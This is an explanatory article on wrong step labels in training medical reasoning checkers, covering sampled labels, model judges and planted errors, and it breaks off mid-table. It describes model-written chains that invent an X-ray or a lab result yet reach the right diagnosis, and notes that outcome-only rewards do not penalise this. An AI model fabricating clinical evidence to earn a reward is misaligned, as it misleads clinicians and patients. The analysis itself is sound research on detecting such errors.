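# Errors in AI-Written Labels for Medical Reasoning, and How Physician Review Corrects Them Before Training

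## Step labels, checkers and the two ways a checker can be wrong

A process reward model (PRM), or checker, is a language model that grades a written chain of reasoning one step at a time. In medicine, a reasoning chain is an argument about a patient or an exam question, split into numbered steps. The checker learns from chains in which every step already has a step label, either "correct" or "erroneous". Language models now write most step labels, and some of these labels are wrong, a problem known as label noise. The noise is systematic when the mistakes follow a pattern rather than occurring at random, and a checker can learn that pattern along with the medicine. One remedy is physician review, in which doctors check and correct the machine-made chains and labels before training.

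Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, print a chain that shows why steps need checking at all. MedPRMBench is a collection of medical chains from Alibaba for training and testing checkers. It came out in April 2026, and a substantial revision since then reports different numbers. The chain, from the revision, concerns a 54-year-old woman with months of dull, continuous pain in the lower right jaw. Dentists have already extracted all her right back teeth, without relief, and a surgeon has removed the nerve that serves the chin on that side. In paraphrase, the chain runs:

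1. Trigeminal neuralgia is out, because the pain is continuous and does not come in bursts.
2. A traumatic neuroma (a painful growth of injured nerve tissue) was possible after the nerve surgery, but imaging rules it out.
3. Infected root stumps now lead the list, because the X-ray showed a 4–5 mm root fragment with signs of infection around it.
4. Given the nerve surgery and the lasting nerve pain, the most likely diagnosis is foreign body neuralgia, which is nerve pain from material left in the tissue.

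The diagnosis in step 4 is right, but step 3 is invented, because the case as printed reports no X-ray. A dentist who acted on step 3 would look for a root fragment that nobody has seen, in a jaw whose back teeth were already removed in a treatment that did not help. Another test chain in the revised paper also reaches the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma, despite an invented finding. Step 5 gives a result for alpha-fetoprotein (AFP), a tumour marker in the blood, although the case contains none, and steps 8 and 9 build on that result.

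A model that grades whole chains by their final answers would pass both. Developers use such grades to choose among candidate answers and as the reward when training a medical model. With that reward, the medical model is not penalized for inventing an X-ray as long as its diagnosis is correct.

Both examples are corrupted chains, which the builders made by having a language model write errors into a clean chain, meaning one with no known error. A clean chain can still be flawed. In the clean version of the jaw-pain chain, two of the four steps consist only of the sentence "Standard processing applied." The labels on the corrupted version are also open to dispute. Only step 3 is marked "erroneous", but step 2 also relies on imaging that the printed case does not contain.

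### How a checker learns from labels

Zheng and colleagues follow the training objective that Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) set out in *Med-PRM* for an earlier medical checker. The model receives the question and the chain as one text, with a special marker at the end of each step. At each marker, it produces two raw scores, one for "+" (correct) and one for "−" (erroneous). A softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability on "+" is the checker's score for that step, *r*.

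Training then compares *r* with the label *y*, which is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "erroneous". The measure of disagreement is cross-entropy, summed over the steps of the chain:

loss = −Σ [ *y* ln *r* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *r*) ]

Only one term in the bracket applies to each step. If the label is "correct", the loss is −ln *r*, which shrinks as *r* approaches 1. If the label is "erroneous", the loss is −ln(1 − *r*), which shrinks as *r* approaches 0. The words between the markers add nothing to the loss. The revised MedPRMBench trains Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this way in one pass over 13,740 chains, half of them clean and half corrupted.

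The formula has no term for whether a step is medically true. It contains *y*, and *y* is whatever the labeller wrote.

Suppose the half-trained checker gives step 3, the invented X-ray, a score of *r* = 0.2, meaning it rates the step "erroneous" with fair confidence. With the right label, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap between the two raw scores is *r* − *y*, here 0.2, so training lowers the score for "+" a little. If the labeller misses the invention and writes "correct", the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61, and the slope is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Training then pushes the score for "+" up four times as hard as the right label would have pushed it down. This ratio is larger for a better checker, reaching nineteen at *r* = 0.05.

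One bad label among thousands does little harm, because the other examples outweigh it. The harm depends on the share of bad labels among steps that look alike to the model. If the training set contains 100 erroneous steps of one kind, such as prescriptions written without an allergy check, and the model cannot tell them apart, it must give them all the same score, *r*. If *k* of them are labelled "correct", the total loss is lowest at *r* = *k*/100. Checkers usually accept a step when *r* is at least 0.5. With 10 wrong labels, the score settles near 0.10 and the checker still flags all 100 steps. With 60, because the labeller regularly overlooks this kind of omission, the score settles near 0.60 and the checker accepts all 100, including the 40 that were labelled correctly. In practice, training stops short of the exact minimum and no two steps are identical, so the change from flagging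 to accepting is less abrupt. The same effect still explains why a modest number of systematic labelling mistakes on one type of error can do more harm than the same number scattered over the whole set.

### Counting missed errors and false alarms

A checker can fail on a step in two ways. It can accept an erroneous step, which is a missed error, or flag a correct one, which is a false alarm. (The same two words fit the labeller, whose missed errors and false alarms are the label noise.) Suppose a chain has ten steps, three of them erroneous. That is close to the average corrupted chain in the revised MedPRMBench, which has 9.6 steps with 3.3 errors. A checker might do this:

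| | Flagged as erroneous | Accepted as correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous steps | 2 | 1 (missed error) | 3 |
| Correct steps | 2 (false alarms) | 5 | 7 |

Error recall, the share of incorrect steps that the checker flags, is 2/3, or 0.67. The false-alarm rate, the share of correct steps that it flags, is 2/7, or 0.29.

Neither number is enough alone, since a checker that flags everything has perfect error recall. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are deserved (here 2 of 4), by taking their harmonic mean. In counts, it is twice the hits, divided by twice the hits plus all the mistakes:

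- F1 for finding erroneous steps: 2 × 2 / (2 × 2 + 1 + 2) = 4/7 = 0.57
- F1 for recognising correct steps: 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 1 + 2) = 10/13 = 0.77

PRMScore is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, here 0.67. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *PRMBench*, a test of checkers on mathematical reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues adopted it as their main measure. Papers usually report it on a scale of 0 to 100. The trained checker in the revised MedPRMBench has F1 scores of 82.5 for erroneous steps and 90.8 for correct ones, which gives a PRMScore of 86.6.

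An average can hide a lot. Here is the same chain with two more imaginary checkers, one lenient and one strict:

| Checker | Missed errors (of 3) | False alarms (of 7) | Error recall | False-alarm rate | F1, erroneous | F1, correct | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Lenient | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Strict | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

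The lenient checker misses two of the three errors. The strict one catches all three but wrongly flags nearly half of the sound steps. Their PRMScores differ by only 0.01, but they have different operating points, meaning different balances between missed errors and false alarms at the chosen threshold. Which checker is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Models with similar PRMScores can make very different errors. In the revised MedPRMBench, HuatuoGPT-o1, an open medical model prompted to label steps, has a PRMScore of 57.9, and the checker that Yun and colleagues released has 56.1. On the corrupted chains, HuatuoGPT-o1 flags 39.9% of the erroneous steps and 24.2% of the correct ones, while the released checker flags 83.8% and 60.1%. PRMScore alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them.

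PRMScore also depends on how common errors are in the test. If the first checker had the same error recall and false-alarm rate but checked 70 correct steps alongside the three erroneous ones, it would still catch two errors but raise 20 false alarms, and its F1 for erroneous steps would fall from 0.57 to 0.16. About a third of the steps in MedPRMBench's corrupted chains are erroneous. The same checker would have a lower F1 for finding errors in the output of a medical model that makes fewer mistakes than that.

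For this reason, it helps to count false alarms on clean chains separately. The clean-chain false-alarm rate is the share of clean chains in which the checker flags at least one step. This rate matters because Zheng and colleagues, like Yun and colleagues, score a whole chain by its lowest step score, so a single false alarm is enough to give a sound chain a low score.

The two false-alarm rates are easy to confuse, but they can differ widely. In the revised MedPRMBench, the trained checker flags 4.8% of the correct steps inside corrupted chains. Clean chains average roughly 8.4 steps, so if the checker flagged their steps independently at the same rate, about a third of clean chains would contain a flag. The actual figure is 2.0%. The checker's false alarms are therefore concentrated in chains that also contain real errors. Perhaps correct steps in those chains often build on an erroneous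 step and so look wrong themselves, or perhaps some of the flagged steps are in fact wrong and were mislabeled as correct.

Strict first-error localisation is a narrower measure that counts a corrupted chain as a success only if the checker's earliest flag falls on the first erroneous step. The checker fails if it misses the error at that step or flags a step before it. Later errors don't affect the result.

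All of these measures change when the threshold moves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold because it depends only on how the checker ranks the steps. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen erroneous one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

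Papers on label noise tend to call a correct step "positive" because its label is a plus sign. Their "false positive" is therefore an erroneous step that passes as correct (a missed error), and their "false negative" is a correct step marked as an error (a false alarm). Yun and colleagues, for example, use "false negatives" for sound steps that an automatic labeller has marked as incorrect. A doctor who thinks of a positive test as one that finds the disease will read both terms backwards. The revised MedPRMBench uses both conventions. Erroneous steps are the positive class in one of its F1 scores, but its analysis of bias calls correct steps "positive-labeled". The terms "missed error" and "false alarm" avoid this confusion.

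### From human labels to machine labels

People wrote the early step labels. The best-known set is PRM800K, from 2023, which covers solutions to mathematics problems. According to Zheng and colleagues, work with PRM800K showed that models trained on step labels clearly outperform models trained on whole-solution labels in mathematical reasoning. The set was also expensive to produce, and a medical version would need annotators who can tell a skipped allergy check from a harmless omission.

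Researchers switched to machine labels to save money. Yun and colleagues put the cost of their machine-labelled training set at under $20, compared with about $20,000 for the training data of UltraMedical, another medical model. The UltraMedical figure is not a price for human step labels, so it gives little idea of what doctors would have charged for the same work. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou describe existing process supervision as relying on neural judges to score the steps, and they count bias among the weaknesses of this approach. Their description is a little too sweeping, since some machine labels come from sampling many answers and others from planting errors on purpose. In all of these methods, though, a machine produces the first version of the label.

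## Labels from sampled answers and from model judges

To label a step in an unaltered reasoning chain, a model can either finish the chain many times from that step and count how often it reaches the right answer, or read the step and judge it. The first method, sampling, gives the wrong label when a correct step is followed by mistakes, or when a wrong step is followed by a right answer reached by luck. A model judge, which is a language model prompted to label the steps of a chain, often favours one label, either "correct" or "erroneous", partly because of how people ask for the labels.

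### Sampled continuations

The method comes from mathematics, where the developers of a 2024 checker called Math-Shepherd proposed it. It needs only questions with a known answer. To label one step:

1. Cut the chain off just after the step.
2. Have a model write the rest of the chain several times, with enough randomness that the versions differ.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one.
4. Turn the number of successes into a label.

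Suppose *S* of the *K* continuations reach the right answer. There are two common ways to turn that into a label:

- soft label = *S* / *K*
- hard label = 1 ("correct") if *S* is at least 1, otherwise 0 ("erroneous")

Both assume that a chain can still reach the right answer after a sound step but not after a wrong one. A case from Yun and colleagues shows how this assumption fails. The patient may have Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder that can affect the eyes. Steps 1 and 2 of the chain correctly trace the bulging eyes to the thyroid. Step 5 then wrongly attributes the eye symptoms to overactive sympathetic nerves. Double vision and eye pain in this disease come from an autoimmune attack on the tissue around the eye. The chain ends on the wrong option, and sampling gave steps 1 and 2 low scores, although the human experts considered them sound.

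The paper does not print the counts, so the ones here are invented. The model continues eight times from step 1 and eight times from step 5. In six of the continuations from step 1, it later makes the same mistake about the nerves, and only two reach the right option. In six of the continuations from step 5, it notices that overactive nerves cannot explain double vision, drops the idea and picks the right option.

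| Step | In truth | Successes | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the thyroid explains the bulging eyes | sound | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | correct |
| 5: overactive nerves explain the double vision | wrong | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | correct |

The soft labels give the sound step 0.25 and the wrong step 0.75. At the usual threshold, a checker that learned these labels exactly would flag the sound step and accept the wrong one. The hard labels mark both steps as correct, which removes the false alarm but leaves the error undetected.

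Some of this noise is due to chance. If the model's true success rate from step 1 were 50%, eight continuations would give two successes or fewer about 14% of the time. More continuations would reduce this error, but the share of successes would then settle on the model's true chance of answering correctly from that point, which depends on the model and the question as well as on the step.

Hard labels are especially sensitive to the question's difficulty. If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in four, the step has a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of being labeled correct, because at least one of eight continuations succeeds that often. If the question is so difficult that the model succeeds only 5% of the time even from a sound step, the chance of at least one success is 34% (1 − 0.95⁸), so about two-thirds of sound steps are labeled wrong. Multiple-choice exams increase the number of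 missed errors, because a blind guess among four options is right one time in four.

### How much noise sampling produces

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human ones. Seven models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, labelled steps from the test set of PRM800K, the human-labelled mathematics dataset. Their labels matched the human ones on 61% to 67% of steps, so a third or more were wrong. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.70.

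Using a larger model did not improve the labels. The general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels on 63% of steps, while the two mathematics models with 1.5 billion parameters each matched about 66%. Xie and colleagues attribute the missed errors to self-correction, which is more common in capable models, and the false alarms to correct steps from which the model fails to reach the right answer. If they are right, a stronger labelling model would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

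They also tested directly whether self-correction explained the noise in the labels. They used another language model to find continuations that explicitly revised the step in question, and counted those continuations as failures. Agreement with the human labels rose for all seven labelling models, in one case from 61% to 71%. Self-correction therefore explains part of the noise, but even in that case 29% of the labels still disagreed with the human labels.

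*SCAN*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, also reports that labelling models overestimate some steps and underestimate others, and it attributes both errors to the models' limited ability. These errors matter for training, since a checker's F1 score on a mathematics test rose from 19.9 to 59.1 with a method that tolerates and corrects noisy labels.

Both papers cover mathematics, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, but many serious errors in medical reasoning don't change the answer. The jaw-pain chain with the invented X-ray still reaches the right diagnosis, and if most continuations do too, the invented X-ray gets a label close to 1. The same problem arises when a chain recommends the right drug without checking for allergies and the exam question asks only for the drug. Sampling more continuations doesn't help, because the error doesn't affect the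 final answer. Sampling was meant to replace grading by final answers, but it has the same weakness on these errors.

### MedS3 and soft labels in medicine

MedS3, a medical system by Jiang and colleagues, applied this method to clinical questions. According to Yun and colleagues, it labels steps with an approach based on Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of partial reasoning chains from the question, and a step's value still depends on how often the chains that pass through it reach the correct answer.

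The title of the MedS3 paper describes its supervision as "soft dual-sided", which probably means that the label is a fraction and applies to both of the checker's outputs. A step with a success rate of 25% would then have a target of 0.25 for "+" and 0.75 for "−". Unlike hard labels, soft labels distinguish a step that succeeds one time in eight from one that succeeds every time. They do not fix the Graves' example, though, because the soft labels there are themselves in the wrong order.

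MedPRMBench offers no evidence on how good MedS3's checker is. The paper's first version listed a MedS3 model among the medical checkers, with a PRMScore of 54.5. In the revision, Zheng and colleagues removed it from that comparison, explaining that the released model answers questions and is not a standalone checker.

### Med-PRM's judge reads medical documents first

Yun and colleagues built Med-PRM to avoid using labels from sampled answers. Their judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, uses retrieved text as well as what it learned in training.

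A search program uses the question and a reasoning chain as its query. It fetches 100 documents from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, the reference work StatPearls, and texts on rare diseases. A second program ranks all 400 and keeps the best 32. The judge then receives retrieved documents, the question, the correct answer and the chain, and gives every step a 1 or a 0. In the Graves' case, the retrieved text describes which eye symptoms the autoimmune attack causes. The judge accepted steps 1 and 2 and rejected steps 5 and 6, as the human experts did.

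A single selected case is weak evidence, so Yun and colleagues also compared labels on 180 steps. They took three easier and three harder questions from their training set and five chains for each. A question counted as easier if Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered it correctly more than 10% of the time, so even the easier questions could still be hard for that model. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's labels and the human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

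| Labelling method | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with documents | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Sampling, soft labels | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Sampling, hard labels | 0.70 | 0.31 |

On the easier questions, the judge does only slightly better than hard sampled labels. On the harder ones, sampling does very poorly, as expected from the arithmetic above for questions that the model can rarely answer. Builders of medical data sets tend to want these harder questions. Zheng and colleagues, for example, kept only questions that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, got wrong at least half the time.

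If the experts and the labeller each marked half of the steps as erroneous, a correlation of 0.71 would mean that they agreed on about 86% of steps, and 0.31 would mean about 66%. The judge, at 0.71, would still mislabel roughly one step in seven.

The sample is also very small. The steps from the harder questions come from 15 chains about three questions, so they are not independent, and three other questions could give quite different figures. If there were 90 such steps and each were treated as independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.59 to 0.80 for the judge and 0.11 to 0.49 for hard sampled labels. Those intervals do not overlap, but they are too narrow because they ignore the dependence between steps.

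The human labels came from two senior medical students, who labelled every step independently, and one physician with four years of clinical experience, who reviewed all their labels and settled the disagreements. The comparison therefore shows how closely the judge matches one small team. It does not separate missed errors from false alarms, so it cannot show which the judge makes more often.

The wording of the judge's prompt seems likely to bias the judge towards marking sound steps as wrong. The prompt introduces the chains as "wrong solutions" and instructs the judge to assess them critically and to give a 0 where the explanation does not match the correct answer. Yun and colleagues do not report a run with neutral wording, so the size of this effect is unknown.

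Results further down the line also favour the judge. Yun and colleagues trained checkers on each type of label and had them choose among 64 chains by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each checker picked the chain whose weakest step scored highest. Averaged over seven medical tests, the accuracy of the chosen answers was:

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checker trained on hard sampled labels | 67.5% |
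| MedS3's checker | 68.8% |
| Checker trained on soft sampled labels | 69.0% |
| Majority vote, with no checker | 70.0% |
| Med-PRM, trained on the judge's labels | 72.4% |

All three checkers trained on sampled labels did worse than a simple majority vote. This does not by itself prove that their labels were bad, because Zheng and colleagues' checker, trained on physician-reviewed labels, also lost to majority voting in five of six comparisons when it had to choose alone. Comparing the checkers with each other is more informative. Med-PRM had the advantage of receiving the retrieved documents while scoring a chain, but a version that used no documents in labelling or scoring still beat the checkers trained on sampled labels.

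### How prompted models label medical steps

Med-PRM's judge was given the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues set a harder task in MedPRMBench, where a model receives only the question and the numbered steps and must mark each step "+" or "−". This is close to the task of a labeller who isn't given the answer, although the models in this test are not making training labels.

The table shows how three of the prompted models performed on the corrupted chains in the revised version. The last column is the share of erroneous steps the model flags minus the share of correct steps it flags. A model that flagged steps at random would score 0, no matter how many it flagged.

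| Model | Erroneous steps flagged | Correct steps accepted | Difference in flagging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 53.3 |
| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 96.4% | 6.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 1.6 |

Meditron3-8B, an open medical model, accepts nearly every step, while QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, flags most steps as errors. Neither model is good at distinguishing correct steps from erroneous ones. QwQ-32B flags 85.7% of the erroneous steps and 84.1% of the correct ones, so its high error recall is almost useless.

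GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, has the highest PRMScore of the prompted models, but at the rates in the table, about a quarter of its labels on an average corrupted chain would be wrong. It would miss about 0.7 of the chain's 3.3 errors and raise about 1.6 false alarms, so nearly four in ten of the steps it marked "erroneous" would be correct. By comparison, marking every step "correct" would mislabel about a third of them.

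These figures may even overstate GPT-5.4's performance. A panel of models that included GPT-5.4 decided whether to accept physicians' corrections, and Zheng and colleagues dropped the cases in which the panel rejected a correction. Dropping those cases probably removed some of the steps on which GPT-5.4 and the physicians disagreed.

Combining several answers from the same model hardly helps. Zheng and colleagues asked four strong models for five independent sets of labels each on 800 of the questions, then combined each model's labels by average score or majority vote. The PRMScore never rose by more than 0.9 points. Combining five attempts should have cancelled out many random mistakes, so the small gain indicates that the mistakes are systematic, with each model mostly repeating its own.

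Model judges' mistakes also vary with the type of error. MedPRMBench counts a needless step as erroneous even if everything in it is true. In one test chain, about a boy with seizures and a brain mass, two added steps suggest another MRI scan and long-term brain-wave monitoring, neither of which would change the possible diagnoses. On chains with this type of error, GPT-5.4 flags only 60.3% of the erroneous steps, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flags 27.2%. The prompt may partly explain this, since it reserves the label "−" for a "clear medical or logical error", and an unnecessary scan is arguably neither.

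For training, the difference between 60.3% and 27.2% could be decisive if the checker cannot tell the erroneous steps in these chains apart. With GPT-5.4's labels, about 40% of them would carry the label "correct", and the checker would still flag them all. With Gemini's labels, about 73% would, and the checker would accept them all. (The chains contain other types of error too, so these rates are only a rough guide to needless steps alone.)

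All of these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. Newer models may well label better, but it is hard to guess how much better from the models Zheng and colleagues tested, because newer versions did not always score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a PRMScore of 65.4, while its predecessor V3.1 has 70.7. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.2 by only 0.8 points.

### The same model, asked differently

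In the first version of MedPRMBench, QwQ-32B appeared to be a lenient judge, flagging 27.1% of the erroneous steps and accepting 79.4% of the correct ones. In the revised version, the same model flags 85.7% of the erroneous steps and accepts 15.9% of the correct ones.

The two versions used the same model but collected its labels differently. According to the first version, Zheng and colleagues scored open models from the probabilities the models assigned to the two labels. For the revision, they reran six open models, including QwQ-32B, and required each to write exactly one label per step. Their program read the labels for all 59,174 steps without failure. Details like these can easily shift a model's apparent bias. A reasoning model may favour one label before working through a step and the other afterwards, and a program that recorded unreadable answers as "correct" would make any model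 look lenient.

Results for other models changed along with QwQ-32B's. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another open reasoning model, went from flagging 17.1% of the erroneous steps to 75.0%, and Qwen3-8B went from 19.7% to 60.4%. GPT-5.4 and Meditron3-8B were not among the six models checked again, and their figures are the same in both versions. Meditron3-8B's extreme leniency could therefore also be partly due to the method.

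The first version suggested that open models were lenient because a model without enough medical knowledge probably accepts steps by default. The new figures for QwQ-32B make that hard to believe as a general rule. The model separated the steps poorly under both methods, with a difference in flagging of 6.5 points in the first version and 1.6 in the revision, but the label it gave when it could not tell them apart changed.

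A smaller test in the revision supports the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, before any training as a checker, on the mathematical chains of PRMBench with two different prompts. With the longer prompt, it flagged 97.5% of the erroneous steps and accepted 10.0% of the correct ones. With the shorter prompt, the figures were 92.1% and 17.9%, and the PRMScore rose from 23.4 to 29.6. The AUROC barely changed, from 65.9% to 64.7%, so the model flagged steps less often with the shorter prompt but was no better at ranking them.

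A developer using a model as a labeller should therefore measure its bias with the exact prompt, output format and parser that will produce the labels. A bias published for another set-up may even be in the opposite direction. If the model provides usable scores, changing the threshold can correct a lean towards one label, but not an inability to tell sound steps from wrong ones.

### Why the released Med-PRM checker flags so many correct steps

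Yun and colleagues trained their released checker on their judge's labels, and in the revised MedPRMBench it accepts only 39.9% of the correct steps. This may be partly because the wording of the judge's prompt led it to mark too many correct steps as wrong, and the checker learned to do the same. Several other things changed between the checker's training and this test, and they could also have lowered the rate.

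The released checker was trained on inputs that began with up to 3,072 tokens of retrieved medical text (a token is a word or a piece of one). For the test, Zheng and colleagues converted the chains to the format of their own checker, which includes only the question and the chain, so the released checker seems to have worked without the documents it was trained to use. They also applied a fixed threshold of 0.5 without adjusting it for the new format. If the new format lowered all the scores, many correct steps would fall below the threshold even if the checker still ranked the steps well.

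The two projects also define an erroneous step differently. Yun and colleagues told their human experts to give a 0 to any step that relies on an earlier critical error. MedPRMBench often marks only the steps that introduce the error. One of its test chains concerns a farmer whose legs tremble only when he stands. Steps 2 and 3 wrongly state that the tremor continues when he sits or lies down, and both are labeled "erroneous". Step 4 relies on this false claim to conclude, wrongly, that he most likely has Parkinson's disease, but it is labeled correct. A checker that flagged step 4 would be right under Yun and colleagues' rule, but MedPRMBench would count the flag as a false alarm.

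The released checker's results fit this explanation. It flags 83.8% of all erroneous steps but only 65.8% of the first errors in each chain. Since chains average 3.3 errors, it must flag roughly nine in ten of the later ones. Zheng and colleagues' own checker shows the opposite pattern, flagging 75.7% of all errors and 92.3% of first errors. The released checker seems to flag steps much more readily after the first error in a chain, as it would if it had learned to reject everything built on a mistake. If so, some of its false alarms are probably steps like the farmer's diagnosis, though nobody has counted how many.

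Researchers cannot separate these causes using a score on someone else's test. To measure the effect of label noise, they need to train the same checker twice, changing only the labels, and test both versions the same way.

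## Labels from deliberately planted errors

A third method plants errors deliberately, whereas sampling and model judges look for errors in a finished chain. Dataset builders start with a chain they assume is correct and have a language model insert an error of a chosen type. They then label the changed steps "erroneous" and all the others "correct".

Suppose step 2 of a clean chain states that the patient's potassium, at 5.8 mmol/L, is too high, and step 3 states that the potassium needs prompt correction. A model rewrites step 2 to say that the potassium is too low. Step 2 is now a planted error labeled "erroneous", and step 3 keeps the label "correct". Nobody had to search for the mistake, but the labels are right only if the untouched steps were already correct, the rewritten step is really wrong, and the change has not made any other step wrong.

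### How MedPRMBench builds its chains

The MedPRMBench team started with about 226,000 questions from seven medical collections: MedQA, MedMCQA, MMLU-Medical, PubMedQA, MedExpQA, MedXpertQA and MedCaseReasoning. After dropping the questions that were easy for GPT-4o-mini, they needed a correct reasoning chain for each remaining question.

MedCaseReasoning, which draws on published case reports, contains expert-written reasoning about the possible diagnoses, which a simple program splits into steps. In the revised version, these expert-written chains make up 47% of the training questions and 57% of the test questions. The other six collections have only questions and answers, so three models (Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2) took turns writing a chain, with up to five attempts per question. The pipeline kept the first chain that reached the right answer. This again grades chains only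 by their final answers, so a chain with an invented X-ray and the right diagnosis would pass.

The pipeline then turns each generated chain into a graph. Three models separately reduce the text to short statements that link two medical facts, such as "dislocation causes backward movement of the upper arm bone". The pipeline keeps a statement if at least two models produced one with nearly the same meaning. In an example about shoulder dislocation, the models produced 36 statements and the pipeline kept 10. The pipeline then removes any part of the graph that doesn't connect to the conclusion, along with direct links between facts that a longer route already connects. A model checks that the remaining graph is enough to reach the answer.

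Each step also gets two marks, one for how dangerous a mistake in that step would be and one for whether the next step depends on it. Finally, the pipeline writes the graph back out as numbered sentences. Expert-written chains don't go through the graph stage but get the same two marks.

The graph helps decide where to plant an error. Each fact in it gets a score:

score = 0.4 × betweenness + 0.35 × 1/distance + 0.25 × relative degree

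Betweenness is the share of shortest routes between other facts that pass through the fact being scored. Distance is the number of links from that fact to the conclusion, and relative degree is its number of links divided by the number the best-connected fact has. A fact that lies on half of the shortest routes, is two links from the conclusion, and has half as many links as the best-connected fact scores 0.2 + 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.5. The pipeline preferentially corrupts high-scoring facts because more of the argument depends on them.

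The team chose the weights by hand. Moving one weight by 0.1 changed the top-ranked target in 1.5% to 14.0% of the 2,997 graphs they checked. They did not compare these targets with randomly chosen ones, so nobody knows whether the graph makes the data better, and in the revision they do not claim that it does.

### The 14 types of error

A model selects which of 14 error types could fit the question, and the pipeline draws one to three of them. Each type's weight in the draw is its target share minus its share so far, so types further below their targets are more likely to be drawn. For example, wrong medical facts (R-1) have a target of 12%, and too few diagnoses (E-5) have a target of 10%. If each had a 9% share so far, the pipeline would be three times as likely to draw R-1 as E-5.

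The last column counts the corrupted chains in the revised version that contain each type, out of 13,370.

| Type | Clinical example | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 Needless step | Ordering an abdominal MRI for a clear-cut case of appendicitis | 3,149 |
| S-2 Circular reasoning | "The patient has hypertension because the blood pressure is high" | 1,964 |
| R-1 Wrong medical facts or evidence | Recommending amoxicillin despite a documented penicillin allergy | 8,282 |
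| R-2 Contradiction between steps | Noting that the patient has no fever, then blaming dehydration on a high fever | 2,968 |
| R-3 Knowledge from the wrong context | Giving a child an adult dose | 2,240 |
| R-4 Confident contradiction of the case | Calling the electrolytes "completely normal" when potassium is 5.8 mmol/L | 2,204 |
| R-5 Missed danger | Giving high-dose anti-inflammatory painkillers to a patient on the blood thinner warfarin | 2,903 |
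| R-6 Invented finding | Calling creatinine, a measure of kidney function, normal when the case gives no result | 5,287 |
| R-7 Wrong timing | Giving a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke after the 4.5-hour window | 2,620 |
| E-1 Skipped prerequisite | Recommending a CT scan with contrast dye without a kidney check | 2,105 |
| E-2 Distraction | Diagnosing an occupational disease from a long but irrelevant work history | 2,057 |
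| E-3 Dismissed alternative | Calling surgery the only option for an early cancer that radiation can also treat | 1,475 |
| E-4 Wrong calculation | Confusing milligrams with micrograms, a thousandfold dosing error | 1,759 |
| E-5 Too few diagnoses | Considering only a heart problem in acute chest pain, and not a torn aorta or a lung clot | 3,760 |

Seven of the error types come from PRMBench, the mathematical test, with new clinical definitions. Two more are altered versions of its types, and five are new, including missed dangers and too few diagnoses. Some types overlap. The builders use amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy as their example of R-1, but it would fit R-5 just as well. This overlap makes comparisons between types less clear, but it doesn't affect the step label, which is "erroneous" either way.

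The models also seem to plant more error types than the pipeline specifies. The pipeline draws at most three types per chain, but the counts in the table average 3.2. R-1 makes up 19% of the types counted, well above its target of 12%. A planted contradiction or invented finding often introduces a false medical claim too, and physicians may have recorded that claim as a second type during their review.

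### Writing the error and checking what changed

The error type determines which steps are suitable for planting it. Missed dangers and skipped prerequisites go into steps with a high danger mark or a prerequisite mark. Wrong facts and invented findings go into steps that make specific medical claims, and a contradiction needs two steps about related findings.

Three language models take turns writing the errors. Each receives the clean chain, a suggested place for the error, a definition of the error type and two worked examples. It returns the corrupted chain and a list of the steps it changed. For a chain with several errors, the pipeline makes a separate version for each error, and a model then merges two or three of these versions.

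The models' lists are unreliable, so a program compares the text of the two chains. It labels a step in the corrupted chain "correct" if it is identical to a clean step, and "erroneous" if it differs from its clean counterpart or is newly inserted, regardless of the model's list. If the program finds no changed step, it discards the chain. Other automatic filters remove few kinds of chain. One rejects a corrupted chain only if its text is less than 10% similar to the clean version, so a heavily rewritten chain can still reach the physicians.

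### Where wrong labels enter

This comparison shows which words changed, but it cannot show whether the new words are wrong or whether the old ones are still right. The first version of MedPRMBench nevertheless said that it would "ensure fully accurate labels".

| Fault | Wrong label that results | Does the text comparison catch it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean chain already contains an error | Missed error, often in both chains | No | Documented, with a rate |
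| The planted change is medically harmless | False alarm | No | An arguable printed case, no rate |
| A later step relies on the error | Missed error | Only if its wording changed | Reasoned from the labelling rules |
| The model deletes a safety check | Missed error | No | Reasoned from the labelling rules |
| The model misreports what it changed | Missed error or false alarm | Yes | Named by the builders, no rate |

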